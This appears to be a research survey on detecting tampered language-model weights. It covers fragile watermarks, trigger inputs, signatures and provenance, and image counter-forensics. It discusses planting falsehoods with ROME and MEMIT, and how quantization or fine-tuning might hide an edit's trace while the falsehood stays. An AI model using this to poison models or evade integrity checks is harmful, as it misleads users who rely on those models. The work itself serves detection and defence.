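*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) dates the first fragile watermarks for neural networks to 2019. Several adapt image methods directly. NeuNAC (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) divides the weights into blocks, recombines the numbers in each block with a secret formula, and adjusts their lowest bits until the results contain the mark. A failed check identifies the altered block, as it does in an image. According to the survey, NeuNAC's main weakness is that it misses some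 changes.

DeepiSign hides a short text about the model, together with a hash of that text, in every layer (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, *DeepiSign*, 2021). It applies a wavelet transform, which separates the broad trends in a sequence of numbers from the fine detail, and then writes the bits of the text and hash into the fine detail at positions that depend on a secret list. A verifier who has the list extracts the text and hash from each layer and checks that they match, and a mismatch identifies the altered layer.

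DeepiSign hashes the text, not the weights, so it detects a change only if the change disturbs the hidden bits. Each layer holds 8,192 of these bits, stored two at a time in about 4,000 numbers, while one layer of the image classifier ResNet18 has almost 1.2 million weights. Changing a handful of weights could therefore leave all the hidden bits intact, but a ROME edit, which alters nearly every weight in a matrix, would probably disturb many of them.

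Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, also tried to repair the damage. They keep only the first eleven bits of each 32-bit weight, which hold the sign, the exponent and two bits of the fraction. One further bit is adjustable, and the other 20 carry the mark. Nine of those check the weight itself. The rest combine its eleven bits with those of the weight before it in a secret order, using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. With four bits in place of eleven:

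```
Previous weight               1011
This weight                   0110
Secret key                    1100
Stored check (XOR of all)     0001
```

If someone destroys the previous weight, applying XOR to the other three rows gives 1011 again.

A damaged weight can be repaired only if the weight holding its backup has survived. When an attacker changes a random 20% of the weights, a fifth of those have also lost their backups, so about 4% of all weights stay broken. When the attacker changes half, a quarter of all weights stay broken. Gao, Yin and colleagues report good recovery when less than 20% of the weights had changed. A ROME edit to GPT-J changes one entire matrix, which is only 1.1% of the model. If each matrix had its own secret order, the program would identify the edited matrix but couldn't repair it, because the backups were stored in that same matrix.

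They estimate that an altered weight has about a one in a million chance of passing both checks. This estimate depends on a stronger calculation than the one in their main example, where the nine bits are the remainder after dividing the preceding 23 bits by 512. In binary, that remainder is just the last nine of those 23 bits. A secure version would need to use a proper hash instead, which they mention as an option.

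The mark also takes up a lot of space in each weight. Replacing 20 bits per weight cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a larger image classifier, from 73.9% to 58.3%. Training the adjustable bit brought it back to 74.0%, but the program used the test images to decide which adjustments to keep, so that figure may be too high. The number format is a bigger obstacle for language models. A bfloat16 weight has only 16 bits, so a 20-bit mark won't fit, and saving a marked 32-bit model in bfloat16 removes most of the mark.

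All these marks also have a problem with keys. Lin and Delp noted that in most fragile schemes for images, anyone who can check a mark can also make one. Anyone with DeepiSign's secret list can also do both. The maker of a public model would therefore have to give the secret to every user, including the attacker, or check every suspect file itself.

### Inputs whose answers change after tampering

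A maker can instead leave the weights alone and look for inputs, called triggers, whose answers are likely to change if anyone modifies the model. The maker records the model's answers before release, and a verifier later compares them with the answers the model gives then. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights, so this also works on a model that someone else runs behind an interface.

He and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. If w stands for the weights, x for the input and f for the output, a small change Δw has roughly this effect:

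```
f(w + Δw, x)  ≈  f(w, x) + (∂f/∂w) Δw
```

The term ∂f/∂w measures how strongly the output depends on each weight. The maker searches for an input that makes it large.

Later methods also look for inputs that the model classifies with little confidence. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, trained a second network to produce such images. For one image, the classifier assigned a probability of about 15% to each of five labels and 25% to a sixth, so a slight change to the model could move another label into first place. They made 100 of these trigger images for each of several image classifiers, then fine-tuned only the classifiers' last layers. With the strongest setting, about a quarter of the triggers kept their labels on average. With the weakest, none of the labels changed, so a verifier would have missed the tampering.

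In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) detected changes to image classifiers using pairs of nearly identical images, one on each side of a classifier's boundary between two answers. If the boundary moves in either direction, it should cross one of the images and change the classifier's answer. After the researchers planted a backdoor, answers changed for 93% to 99.6% of the pairs, depending on the classifier, compared with 0% to 3.2% of ordinary test images. They also fine-tuned the classifiers with a learning rate of one billionth. On two of them, answers changed for about three quarters of the pairs and none of the ordinary images.

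In *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained models that produce pictures to answer a trigger image with a recognisable pattern, such as a coloured patch, which should disappear when someone modifies the model. They report beating two other methods by 94%, but both were robust watermarks, which are supposed to survive modification, so the margin is less impressive than it sounds.

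| Method | What the verifier needs | Where the change is | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepiSign | All weights, secret list | Layer | Four image classifiers, after poisoning and fine-tuning |
| Self-checking weights | All weights, secret key | Single weight | Four image classifiers, after random changes |
| Generated triggers (Yin and colleagues) | Labels for 100 images | Unknown | Image classifiers, after fine-tuning |
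| Paired triggers (Gao, Tang and colleagues) | Class scores for 150 pairs, a key | Unknown | Three image classifiers, after backdoors, fine-tuning, pruning and quantization |
| Trained triggers (Robinette and colleagues) | Outputs for trigger images | Unknown | Seven image-producing or image-labelling models, after three kinds of modification |

### Would a trigger notice one edited fact?

Nobody seems to have published a test of these triggers on a knowledge edit in a language model, but they could work. A ROME edit slightly changes the edited matrix's output even for most unrelated prompts, and every later layer passes the change on. The maker therefore wouldn't have to guess which fact an attacker will change.

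Even ordinary questions might be enough to reveal tampering. Planting misinformation in Llama 3 with ROME lowered its score on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions by 1.1 percentage points. At least 1.1% of its answers must have changed, and possibly more, since any newly correct answers would have offset some of the newly wrong ones. Suppose the maker had recorded the original model's answers to 300 such questions, and each had an independent 1% chance of changing. The chance that none changed would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A benchmark score doesn't show how many answers changed, because it counts only the correct ones. Answers should change even more often on prompts that leave the model nearly undecided.

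Fragile watermarks would also react to harmless differences. Two processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the output when two words are almost equally likely. Quantization has a much larger effect. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the output of 31 commercial interfaces serving Llama models with that of Meta's own weights, and 11 differed. A changed response to a trigger would therefore not show whether an attacker had altered the model or a company had compressed it to save money. AlphaEdit, which tries to leave ordinary outputs alone, would probably disturb fewer triggers than ROME.

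Triggers must also stay secret. An attacker who knew them could test the edited model on them before uploading it, and a dishonest operator could send just those prompts to an unedited copy.

### Hashes and signatures

Calculating a hash is much simpler for a user who has the whole file. The standard SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and an attacker has no practical way to make an altered file with the same hash, whether they change one weight or all of them.

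The user must then know what the hash should be. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) explains that a recorded hash can show that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that it was "ever the right bytes". An attacker who controls a model's page can replace both the file and the published hash.

To create a digital signature, the maker signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Users can't sign with the public key. This solves a problem with most fragile watermarks, where anyone who can check the mark can also forge it.

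The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models. The signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signature therefore covers the templates and built-in instructions as well as the weights, so it would expose an altered template that a watermark in the weights would miss. It would also expose a mix of files from two releases, similar to Holliman and Memon's mosaic, because the files would not match the list. But an attacker can still offer a complete old release with its genuine signature, so the user also has to know which version to expect.

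Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the format combines the list and its signature in a single extra file that sits beside the others. A maker can sign with a company certificate, a plain pair of keys or Sigstore, a public service that issues short-lived certificates to people who log in with an existing account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that, to check a Sigstore signature, a user has to enter the identity they expect and the login service that verifies it. This protects against a lookalike account, provided the user gets the identity from somewhere other than the page offering the file.

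NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign each change to a repository and displays a badge when the signature is valid, though a developer whose code fetches a model by name may never see the badge. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partners in several countries advised organisations to use signatures and checksums to confirm where each part of an AI system came from and that nobody had altered it.

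A signature also has to come from the right party. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys sites that distribute ordinary software, some of which sign everything users upload. Such a signature protects against a tampered copy on another server. But if an attacker uploads a release with a stolen password token, the site signs it as it would a genuine one. A model hub that signed every upload would likewise have signed PoisonGPT.

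### When a watermark could still help

If a user has the complete file, the maker's signature and a reliable way to know the maker's identity, a fragile watermark adds almost nothing. The signature detects every change, doesn't reduce the model's accuracy and doesn't require a shared secret.

Abuadbba and colleagues argue that a separate signature can get lost, or that an attacker can remove it. Losing the signature matters only if users accept unsigned files, and a watermark has the same limitation, since it protects only people who know to look for it. Lin and Delp add that a signature shows that a picture has changed but not where. For an open-weight model, though, the checker can usually get the original and subtract its weights from the suspect copy's to find the changes.

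Format conversion is a better argument for fragile watermarks over signatures. Moving unchanged weights to another file format changes the file's hash, so the old signature fails. A mark in the weights would survive, but so would a hash calculated from the weights alone in a fixed order. Quantization is harder to handle because it changes the weights. It breaks a mark in the lowest bits, and a verifier can't tell whether an attacker or legitimate quantization broke it.

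Image specialists had the same problem with JPEG and developed semi-fragile watermarks, which tolerate compression but not other changes. Rey and Dugelay describe one by Lin and Chang that compares the same DCT coefficient in two blocks and hides a record of which is larger. JPEG divides both coefficients by the same quantization step, so they may become equal, but their order never reverses.

Rounding weights to bfloat16 also preserves their order. A maker could therefore record which weight is larger in each of 10,000 secretly chosen pairs, and plain rounding would reverse none of them. An edit to GPT-J with a singular value of 1 would reverse one or two pairs per thousand within the edited matrix, according to a rough estimate that assumes typical weights of about 0.02. That difference would be detectable, but fine-tuning would also reverse pairs, and so can many four-bit formats, because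 they scale groups of weights separately. Gao, Cheng and Yin mention a 2024 semi-fragile method for models that accepts pruning and rejects backdoors, and they note that the boundary between the two is difficult to set.

If the signed original is still available, it is easier to download it, check its signature, repeat the conversion and compare the two converted files. This is practical for many conversions because they take little computing and give the same result every time.

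The case for a watermark is strongest when users can reach a model only through an interface. They never receive a file to hash, and the operator can show a valid signature for one model while running another. The watermark's triggers produce false alarms, but they test the model the operator is actually running.

### Signed photographs

Camera makers have sold signing systems for years, and these can fail even when the mathematics is sound. Canon's high-end cameras could attach a code to each picture, calculated with a secret key inside the camera, and the company sold a kit for checking the code. In November 2010, the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the key. It published forgeries that passed Canon's check, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon.

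Nikon used public-key signatures, so its checking software did not need the private key. But every camera that signed pictures still contained that key, and in April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted Nikon's key too. Both companies had sold devices containing a signing key to the people the key was supposed to guard against. A model's maker is in a better position because it can keep the key on its own premises.

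Newer cameras follow C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA camera attaches a signed record to each picture, and editing programs can later add their own signed records. Each signer has a certificate, which the issuer can cancel.

Nikon brought the system to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found that he could get a forgery signed without extracting a key. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new exposure with an unsigned picture from another camera, and the Z6III signed the result as its own. Nikon suspended the service in September and then revoked all the certificates it had issued. That also removed the protection from genuine photographs, because forgeries carried equally valid signatures.

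This failure is the more worrying one for models. An attacker who changes the weights before the maker's release program signs them gets a genuine signature on an altered file. Attackers can also target the login used for signing. The software security company Chainguard found a flaw in Sigstore that could turn one stolen login token into permanent access to signing (Chainguard, *No, not RSA-2048*).

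A signature also doesn't show whether the signer is honest. Someone can plant a falsehood in a fine-tuned model, publish it under an invented name and sign it properly, and every signature check will pass. Once somebody discovers the falsehood, though, users can link that file to the signer's other uploads through the signature.

### Proof of how a model was made

Software publishers try to close part of this gap with provenance statements. Nesbitt describes one common kind, which identifies the source code, the exact version and the automated process that built the program. A similar statement for a model would list its base model, training data and code, with a hash of each. Mithril's AICert, the tool the PoisonGPT article advertised, was meant to produce such statements. A user who trusted the machine that made the statement could rule out a knowledge edit between the end of training and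 the release.

Linux distributions such as Debian go further and build programs themselves from source code that approved contributors upload. A hub can't afford to retrain large models, but it could make the quantized copies itself from signed originals, which would remove one of the easiest places to hide an edit.

A method called proof of learning checks training without repeating all of it. The trainer saves many intermediate checkpoints and records which data came between them. A verifier repeats a few of these steps and compares the results. A knowledge edit would appear as a jump between checkpoints that training on the recorded data doesn't reproduce. But different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the verifier has to allow some mismatch, and a small edit might fall within it.

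A falsehood planted with synthetic documents would pass even a perfect check of this kind, because the model did learn it from the recorded data. But the record would contain the false documents, so someone who read them could find the claim without querying the model.

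## What later processing and large-scale screening do to detection

A photograph from the internet has usually passed through at least one social network before an examiner sees it. Most networks shrink and recompress pictures to save space, which can weaken or erase the fine detail that forensic tests depend on. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) points out that platforms don't disclose their processing, so the examiner often can't tell what happened to a picture. *TrueFake* (2025) measured the changes by posting 60,000 pictures on each of three networks. X didn't alter pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels, so a small forgery could keep traces that a larger one would lose.

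The best recent measurements are for pictures made entirely by AI, not doctored photographs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random generated picture above a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.775 as JPEG compression became stronger. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) cites an earlier comparison that found a larger drop. In that comparison, detectors that look for an image generator's fingerprints often fell to near chance on processed pictures, while detectors based on models that handle both pictures and text did better.

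In *TextRich* (2026), blurring hardly changed the accuracy of the best detector, NPR, but compression and shrinking lowered it. For the harsher test set in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), researchers sent 20,000 pictures through platforms such as WhatsApp and Instagram two to six times.

Someone who downloads an edited model may fine-tune it, compress it or merge it with another model before uploading it again. These changes can remove the planted falsehood, the trace left by the edit, both or neither. Removing only the trace is the dangerous case, because the model still outputs the falsehood but a checker finds no sign of the edit. Most experiments have tested only whether the falsehood survives.

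### Fine-tuning an edited model

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and training method. They planted facts in a model, trained it on unrelated questions and checked whether it still gave the planted answers. The table gives success rates, in percent, for 100 facts from zsRE.

| Editor | Model | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
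|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 2 7B | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them from Llama 2, so users can't rely on it to clean a model. LoRA weakened the edits every time but left most of them working. Edits made in large batches were more fragile. After LoRA training, the success rate in GPT-J was 67% for 10,000 MEMIT edits and 89% for 100.

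As with removing patterns from a matrix, erasing the falsehood didn't always restore the true answer. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Planted answers tended to survive if they were common words, such as "English" or "piano", and to disappear if they were rarer.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared planted facts with facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. About 80% of the original facts survived each of four kinds of further training, but generally fewer of the planted ones did. Planted facts survived better when the further training did not change the edited layer. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, facts planted in an early layer survived as well as the original ones.

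Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit in Llama 2, where training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training all layers. This finding needs another test, because the success rate after training all layers is 91% in this comparison but 49% to 57% in their main results for the same model, editor and number of facts.

Neither study ran a detector on the fine-tuned models, but Cheng and colleagues compared hidden states and found that fine-tuning changed them much more than editing did. After fine-tuning, edited and unedited models had similar hidden states, so a detector that reads hidden states would probably have more trouble finding the edits. However, the edits that survived fine-tuning had changed the hidden states more than those that disappeared, so the falsehoods that last may also be easier to detect. That comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind.

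The trace in the weights may be more durable. Suppose fine-tuning changes each weight in GPT-J's edited matrix, which has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, by a random amount of typical size s. The strongest pattern in these random changes has a singular value of about

```
s × (√4,096 + √16,384)  =  s × (64 + 128)  =  192 s
```

If s is 0.0001, that is about 0.02, and an edit with a singular value of 1 would be about 50 times stronger. But real fine-tuning is not random. It concentrates much of its effect in a few strong patterns, which is why Zhong and Raghunathan could monitor fine-tuned models. These patterns might be as strong as the edit.

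Adapter training can leave the trace intact. If a developer shares the adapter as a separate file, the edited weights don't change. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights, any matrix the adapter doesn't cover also stays the same. An adapter for attention matrices alone would therefore preserve a ROME edit in a feed-forward matrix, and a checker would still get an alarm even if the model had stopped giving the planted answer.

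Falsehoods learned from documents can fade as well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added text to small models' original training data to make them prefer one name over another. In a model with 65 million weights, this raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points of that remained after the model learned to follow instructions. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% of the effect remained.

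*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* still provides the clearest example of a falsehood outlasting its trace. Mixing web pages into the training data largely hid the trace but often left the falsehood intact. However, the researchers added those pages while planting the falsehood, not afterwards.

### Compression to fewer bits

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, planted facts in Llama 3 8B, 50 at a time, and then compressed the model with two common quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ. AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the model's output, and GPTQ adjusts later weights to make up for rounding errors in earlier ones. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's answers match the planted ones. The unedited model scored 0.02. The last column gives accuracy on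 the MMLU exam for the models edited with MEMIT.

| Compression | Planted by fine-tuning | Planted by MEMIT | Planted by LoRA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| AWQ, 2 bits | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

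Most falsehoods survived compression to four bits. Stronger compression removed more of them but also damaged the model, and at two bits its exam score was close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Deleting weights had a similar effect. MEMIT's score was 0.87 after the SparseGPT method deleted 25% of the weights and 0.03 after it deleted 65%, which also lowered the exam score to 0.29.

An attacker can also edit a model that is already compressed. MEMIT scored 0.92 on a version that AWQ had reduced to four bits. Edits stored as separate adapters also survive compression well. In *LadderEdit* (2026), rounding the adapters for 2,000 edits to eight bits lowered their average score only from 0.94 to 0.93.

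Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not look for traces. Compression destroys anything that depends on the lowest bits, but a rank-one pattern spread across a whole matrix should be harder to erase. For a rough estimate, take GPT-J's matrix with typical weights of about 0.02, and suppose that the compressed format spaces its values evenly between −0.055 and 0.055. The typical rounding error is the spacing divided by √12, and the strongest pattern in the errors is again about 192 times that:

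```
Bits    Spacing    Typical error    Strongest pattern in the errors
8       0.0004     0.00012          0.02
4       0.0073     0.0021           0.41
3       0.0157     0.0045           0.87
```

If a checker subtracted the uncompressed base model from the compressed model, an edit with a singular value of 1 would be obvious at eight bits, visible at four and almost lost at three. Compressing the base model in the same way before subtracting should help, since most weights would round to the same value in both copies. Weaker edits, which MEMIT often produces, would disappear with less compression. Four-bit compression could therefore plausibly hide the trace of a MEMIT edit while leaving the false fact in place, but nobody seems to have tested this.

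### Merging with another model

Merging an edited model with a clean copy in equal parts halves the edit. In the earlier two-number example, ROME changed the output for the subject's key from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the merged matrix would give (2, 1). Whether the merged model would still output the falsehood depends on how much stronger the edit was than it needed to be. The trace is also halved but keeps its direction, so a checker who subtracted the clean model would still see a single pattern that points to the same subject.

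No published study seems to have examined either question for knowledge edits. The closest evidence comes from models trained on poisoned data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found four papers that tested repairing such models, either by mixing in clean weights or by combining fine-tuning with the removal of some weights. All four reported that the repair worked. But the changes in a poisoned model may be spread over many matrices, so the result may not apply to a single strong edit.

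### Honest changes and false alarms

Most of the files a hub would screen have been changed for legitimate reasons. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* reports a July 2025 count of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. If the hub has kept growing by 100,000 models a month since then, it now has about 3.5 million. Recorded parent-child links don't show how many of these are derived from other models, because a merged model has several parents and many models have no recorded parent.

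*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counts 146 recorded descendants of one IBM base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that 7% of downloads go to models with at least two rounds of changes. A checker also can't always tell what kind of change to expect. Hugging Face, for example, has no single label for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

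Since LoRA training and honest factual updates are low-rank too, a test that flags low-rank changes would mostly find legitimate work.

### Screening a million files

Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 files, of which 100 contain an implanted falsehood. (The 100 is illustrative, since nobody knows the real number.) A test with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 99 of the tampered files along with 9,999 unaltered ones, so only about 1% of the alarms would be real. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, one person working full time would need about five years to check them all.

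A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first:

```
                         Tampered     Honest     Share of alarms that are real
All files                     100    999,900
Flagged by one test            99      9,999     1%
Flagged by both tests          98        100     49%
```

Two tests that look for the same trace tend to raise the same false alarms. If both flag strong low-rank changes, a LoRA model with no planted facts that triggers one will probably trigger the other. If the second test repeats 80% of the first one's false alarms, both tests would still flag about 8,000 files with no planted facts, and only 1.2% of the remaining alarms would be real.

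Such tests also miss the same files. EditScope and the detectors that look for unusual confidence both depend on the model's overconfidence in the planted answer, so an edit that avoids this could escape both. Comparing weights and comparing answers with those of independent models would be a better pair of tests. Even these would not be fully independent of each other, because a model fine-tuned heavily on medicine might have both unusual weights and unusual medical answers.

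With a single test, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one honest file in 10,000, before half the alarms were real. A hub can also raise the share of real alarms by first checking files that uploaders describe as exact copies, because honest fine-tuning can't cause a false alarm there.

### A fair test of detectors

Image forensics had organised evaluations long before anyone edited facts in language models. *Noiseprint* (2018) describes test collections that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed for Media Forensics, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams ran their detectors on files without knowing which had been altered. *FaceForensics* (2018) reports that the 2017 collection had 2,520 manipulated images but only 23 manipulated videos with known answers. By 2019, according to *We Need No Pixels* (2019), NIST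 had collected over 11,000 videos of well-documented origin and 4,000 manipulated ones.

Expert manipulators made the 2018 images by hand, with changes ranging from pasting in objects to blurring or sharpening the whole picture (*On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (2023)). They recorded every step, including attempts to hide the traces (*Learning Transformation-Aware Embeddings for Image Forensics* (2020)), so the organisers could study which operations defeated a detector.

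The programme also set two versions of a task in which systems had to work out how related pictures descended from one another. In the harder version, a system first had to find the related pictures, which the easier version supplied. Tests of model detectors need the same distinction. Youssef and colleagues gave EditScope the right matrix and editor, which corresponds to the easier version. A full test would give a detector only a suspect file and a large collection of possible base models.

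A similar evaluation for language models should include editing methods that the detectors' developers have never seen, because detectors can fail on unfamiliar methods. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that the image detector NPR was 99.9% accurate on pictures from ProGAN, the generator used for its training examples, but 49.8% accurate on one set of face swaps.

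The untampered models should include LoRA fine-tunes, merges, quantized copies and honest knowledge edits, saved in the same formats as the tampered ones. Otherwise a detector might learn to recognise the format rather than the tampering. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, compression seemed to improve one detector because the real pictures were already JPEGs and the generated ones were not. When the researchers saved every picture as a JPEG of the same quality before the test, half of the improvement disappeared.

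Each model should also appear in several processed versions, with a record of whether each version still produces the falsehood. The organisers could then tell whether a detector that reported nothing had missed the falsehood or was correct because that version no longer produced it.

The share of tampered files also affects how many alarms are correct. In the test set for *We Need No Pixels*, 336 of 1,097 videos were manipulated. With that mix, 98% of the alarms from a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct, compared with 1% on the imaginary hub. An evaluation for model hubs should therefore report recall at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.01%.

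Measuring such a low rate takes many honest models. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of raising none. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 honest models with no false alarms. A hub already has that many fine-tuned models, but someone would have to investigate every alarm to confirm it was false.

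## How forgers answered image forensics, and what follows for model weights

A forger who knows how a test works can change a forgery to pass it, which specialists call counter-forensics. Image researchers have published such techniques since 2005, mostly to find out how reliable the detectors were, and other researchers then looked for the traces that the techniques left. Researchers have hardly begun to do the same with model weights, so the history of image forensics is the best available evidence of what might happen.

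### Disguising a resized object

Examiners can find an enlarged object because many of its pixels equal the average of their neighbours, in a repeating pattern. The pattern repeats because the editing program places new pixels at regular positions between the old ones. Böhme and Kirchner (2012), in *Counter-Forensics*, describe a disguise that they had published four years earlier, which shifts each position by a small random amount. For the earlier row of pixels, 10, 20, 40 and 30, it might produce these new ones:

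```
Position between the old pixels    0.4   0.7   0.4
New pixel                          14    34    36
Average of its neighbours          15    30    35
Difference                         -1     4     1
```

Ordinary enlargement put every new pixel exactly halfway, so all three differences were zero.

Random shifts make sharp edges look jagged, so the program makes the shifts smaller there. It handles the smooth content of the picture separately with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. In tests on up to 200 pictures, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate reliably found ordinary rotation and enlargement but found only 10% to 20% of the disguised cases. The disguise typically changed a pixel's brightness by about 3 to 8 steps out of 255 compared with ordinary resizing.

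Böhme and Kirchner suspected that their method left new traces, and its median filter was an obvious possible source. By 2010, Kirchner and Fridrich had built a detector for median filtering. Fontani and Barni, in *Hiding Traces of Median Filtering in Digital Images*, then proposed a way to conceal those traces. *Robust Resampling Detection in Digital Images* reports that resizing a picture several times and filtering it also hid the original pattern well, and proposes a detector that resists some of these attacks.

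A similar contest took place over contrast. Raising a picture's contrast leaves gaps and spikes in its histogram of brightness values, and in 2010 Cao and colleagues hid them by adding noise to the affected pixels. In a test based on 693 photographs, an existing detector caught every ordinary contrast change at a false-positive rate of 10%, but none of the disguised ones at a rate of 5%. Other researchers then looked for the disturbance that the added noise caused in statistics on pairs of pixels. In response, *ACE*, by Ravi, Subramanyam and Emmanuel, presented a method that changes contrast without distorting either kind of statistic much.

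### Filling the gaps in a JPEG histogram

JPEG compression rounds each DCT coefficient to a multiple of the quantization step, which leaves gaps in the coefficients' histogram. In 2010, Matthew Stamm, K. J. Ray Liu and colleagues published a way to fill these gaps. In uncompressed photographs, the values of most coefficients follow a smooth curve with a sharp peak at zero. Their program estimates that curve from the compressed image's histogram, then adds random noise to each coefficient so that the histogram matches the curve. A forger could then save the picture again, and an examiner would see signs of only one compression.

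The researchers tested the method on 244 pictures. After the treatment, a standard tool detected earlier compression in 4% of pictures first saved at quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50. Böhme and Kirchner point out that the original paper left out the tool's false-positive rate and its detection rate on untreated pictures, although that detection rate was probably close to 100%.

The added noise turned out to be a trace. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics*, compressed suspect pictures again at different quality settings and measured how noisy the results were. A small example shows why this works. Suppose the first compression used a step of 10 and turned four coefficients into 20, and the forger's noise then changed them to 17, 19, 22 and 24:

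```
After the forger's noise       17   19   22   24
Compressed with a step of 6    18   18   24   24
Compressed with a step of 10   20   20   20   20
```

The noise has to stay within the rounding range of the original step, or the histogram would have the wrong shape. Compressing with the same step therefore removes all of it. An examiner who tries one setting after another will see the noise drop suddenly at the original one. The method detected 97% of the treated pictures and estimated their original quality accurately. An improved version in *Revealing the trace of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (2013) was 93% accurate on average, and more than 99% accurate when the researchers left out pictures that the first compression had barely changed.

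Böhme and another colleague found a different weakness in the Stamm method. Compression often rounds every coefficient for fine detail in a picture to zero, which leaves no bars from which to estimate the curve. The Stamm method left those coefficients at zero, which is very unusual in an uncompressed photograph. Böhme and his colleague built a detector for the zeros, repaired the forger's method by filling in plausible values, and then built a second detector that caught the repaired version, using a technique for finding hidden messages. The second detector shifts the picture's block grid by a few pixels and checks whether the statistics change, which they should not do if the picture was never compressed.

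Valenzise and colleagues, who had exposed the noise, then developed a new way to evade detection. In *Detectability-quality trade-off in JPEG counter-forensics* (2014), they filled the gaps and then removed noise from the picture. When they used a noise-removal method designed for JPEG pictures, published detectors did no better than random guessing. The method in *A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics* also defeated the detector that shifts the grid.

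### Copying a camera's noise pattern

A forger can also add evidence that a picture is genuine. In 2007, Gloe, Kirchner and colleagues made pictures from a Canon S70 look as if they came from a Canon S45. They photographed total darkness and evenly lit surfaces with the S70 to measure its sensor pattern precisely. They then removed that pattern from the S70's pictures and inserted the S45's. The fakes matched the S45 about as strongly as its own pictures did.

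A forger who can't borrow the victim's camera has to estimate its noise pattern by averaging pictures that the victim has published. In their paper on sensor noise, Goljan and colleagues describe how the victim can prove the forgery with what they call the triangle test. The test works because averaging weakens the random noise in those pictures but doesn't remove it, so the forgery contains a faint copy of the random noise from each one.

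Suppose a picture's random noise is 100 times as strong as the camera's fixed pattern, when we measure strength by the sum of the squared values. Any two pictures from the same camera share the pattern, which we can count as 1. If the forger averaged N stolen pictures, the forgery also contains 1/N of each one's random noise:

```
Overlap with an innocent picture              1
Overlap with one of 20 stolen pictures        1 + 100/20     =  6
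Overlap with one of 100 stolen pictures       1 + 100/100    =  2
Overlap with one of 1,000 stolen pictures     1 + 100/1,000  =  1.1
```

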